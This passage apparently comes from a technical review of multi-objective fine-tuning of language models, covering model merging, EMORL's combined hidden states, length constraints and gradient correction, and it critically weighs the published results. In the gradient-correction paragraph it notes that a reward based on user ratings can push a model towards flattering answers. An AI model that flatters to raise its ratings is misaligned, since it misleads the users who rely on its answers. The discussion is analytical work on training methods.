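Merging recovers the lost accuracy on AIME but leaves MATH 0.2 points below the original, although Liu and colleagues say it recovers all of the loss. The AIME recovery amounts to about one question out of 30, and average accuracy over the five sets had not fallen before merging. The merged model also writes longer answers, with 5,013 tokens on AIME instead of 3,867, so a looser length limit might have achieved the same result. Merging needs no further training, so it takes little compute to try.

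*EMORL* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains a separate model for each objective. It then combines the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) and uses a grid search to find the best weight for each model. The developer can change the balance between objectives later without retraining, but producing an answer presumably requires running every model.

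Kong and colleagues tested this on replies in which a counsellor reflects back what a client has said. Text classifiers scored the replies. The task has no single correct answer, so the test can't show how much accuracy the method keeps. They report "comparable performance" to existing methods across the objectives, with less training data and time (about 17,500 examples and 6,600 seconds).

Training for one objective at a time is also risky. Lu and Jiang's conciseness-only model got nothing right, so combining it with another model seems unlikely to be useful. DLER's short-answer model was a better candidate for combining because its training also rewarded correctness.

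### Which failures each family can address

Constraints help when the developer knows what length or accuracy is acceptable but not which weight will produce it. An unrealistic limit still does harm. Suppose half the questions need 500 tokens and the other half need 3,000, for an average of 1,750. If the average is limited to 1,000 tokens, even the best policy can answer only half of the hard questions in full. If it gives nearly empty answers to the other hard questions, its overall accuracy is 75%.

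Gradient correction helps when some update would improve both objectives but the update from the weighted sum would not. It can't fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. If users rate flattering answers higher, the gradient for user ratings points towards flattery, and the correction can only reduce the damage that raising those ratings does to the other objectives.

Merging can restore a skill that the original model had and later training weakened. It helps much less when the original model was also inaccurate, as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base was before Lu and Jiang trained it. That model gained nearly all its accuracy from the same training that later reduced it. A checkpoint saved near the run's peak accuracy would be a better model to merge with, but the developer would need to have tracked accuracy separately to identify it.
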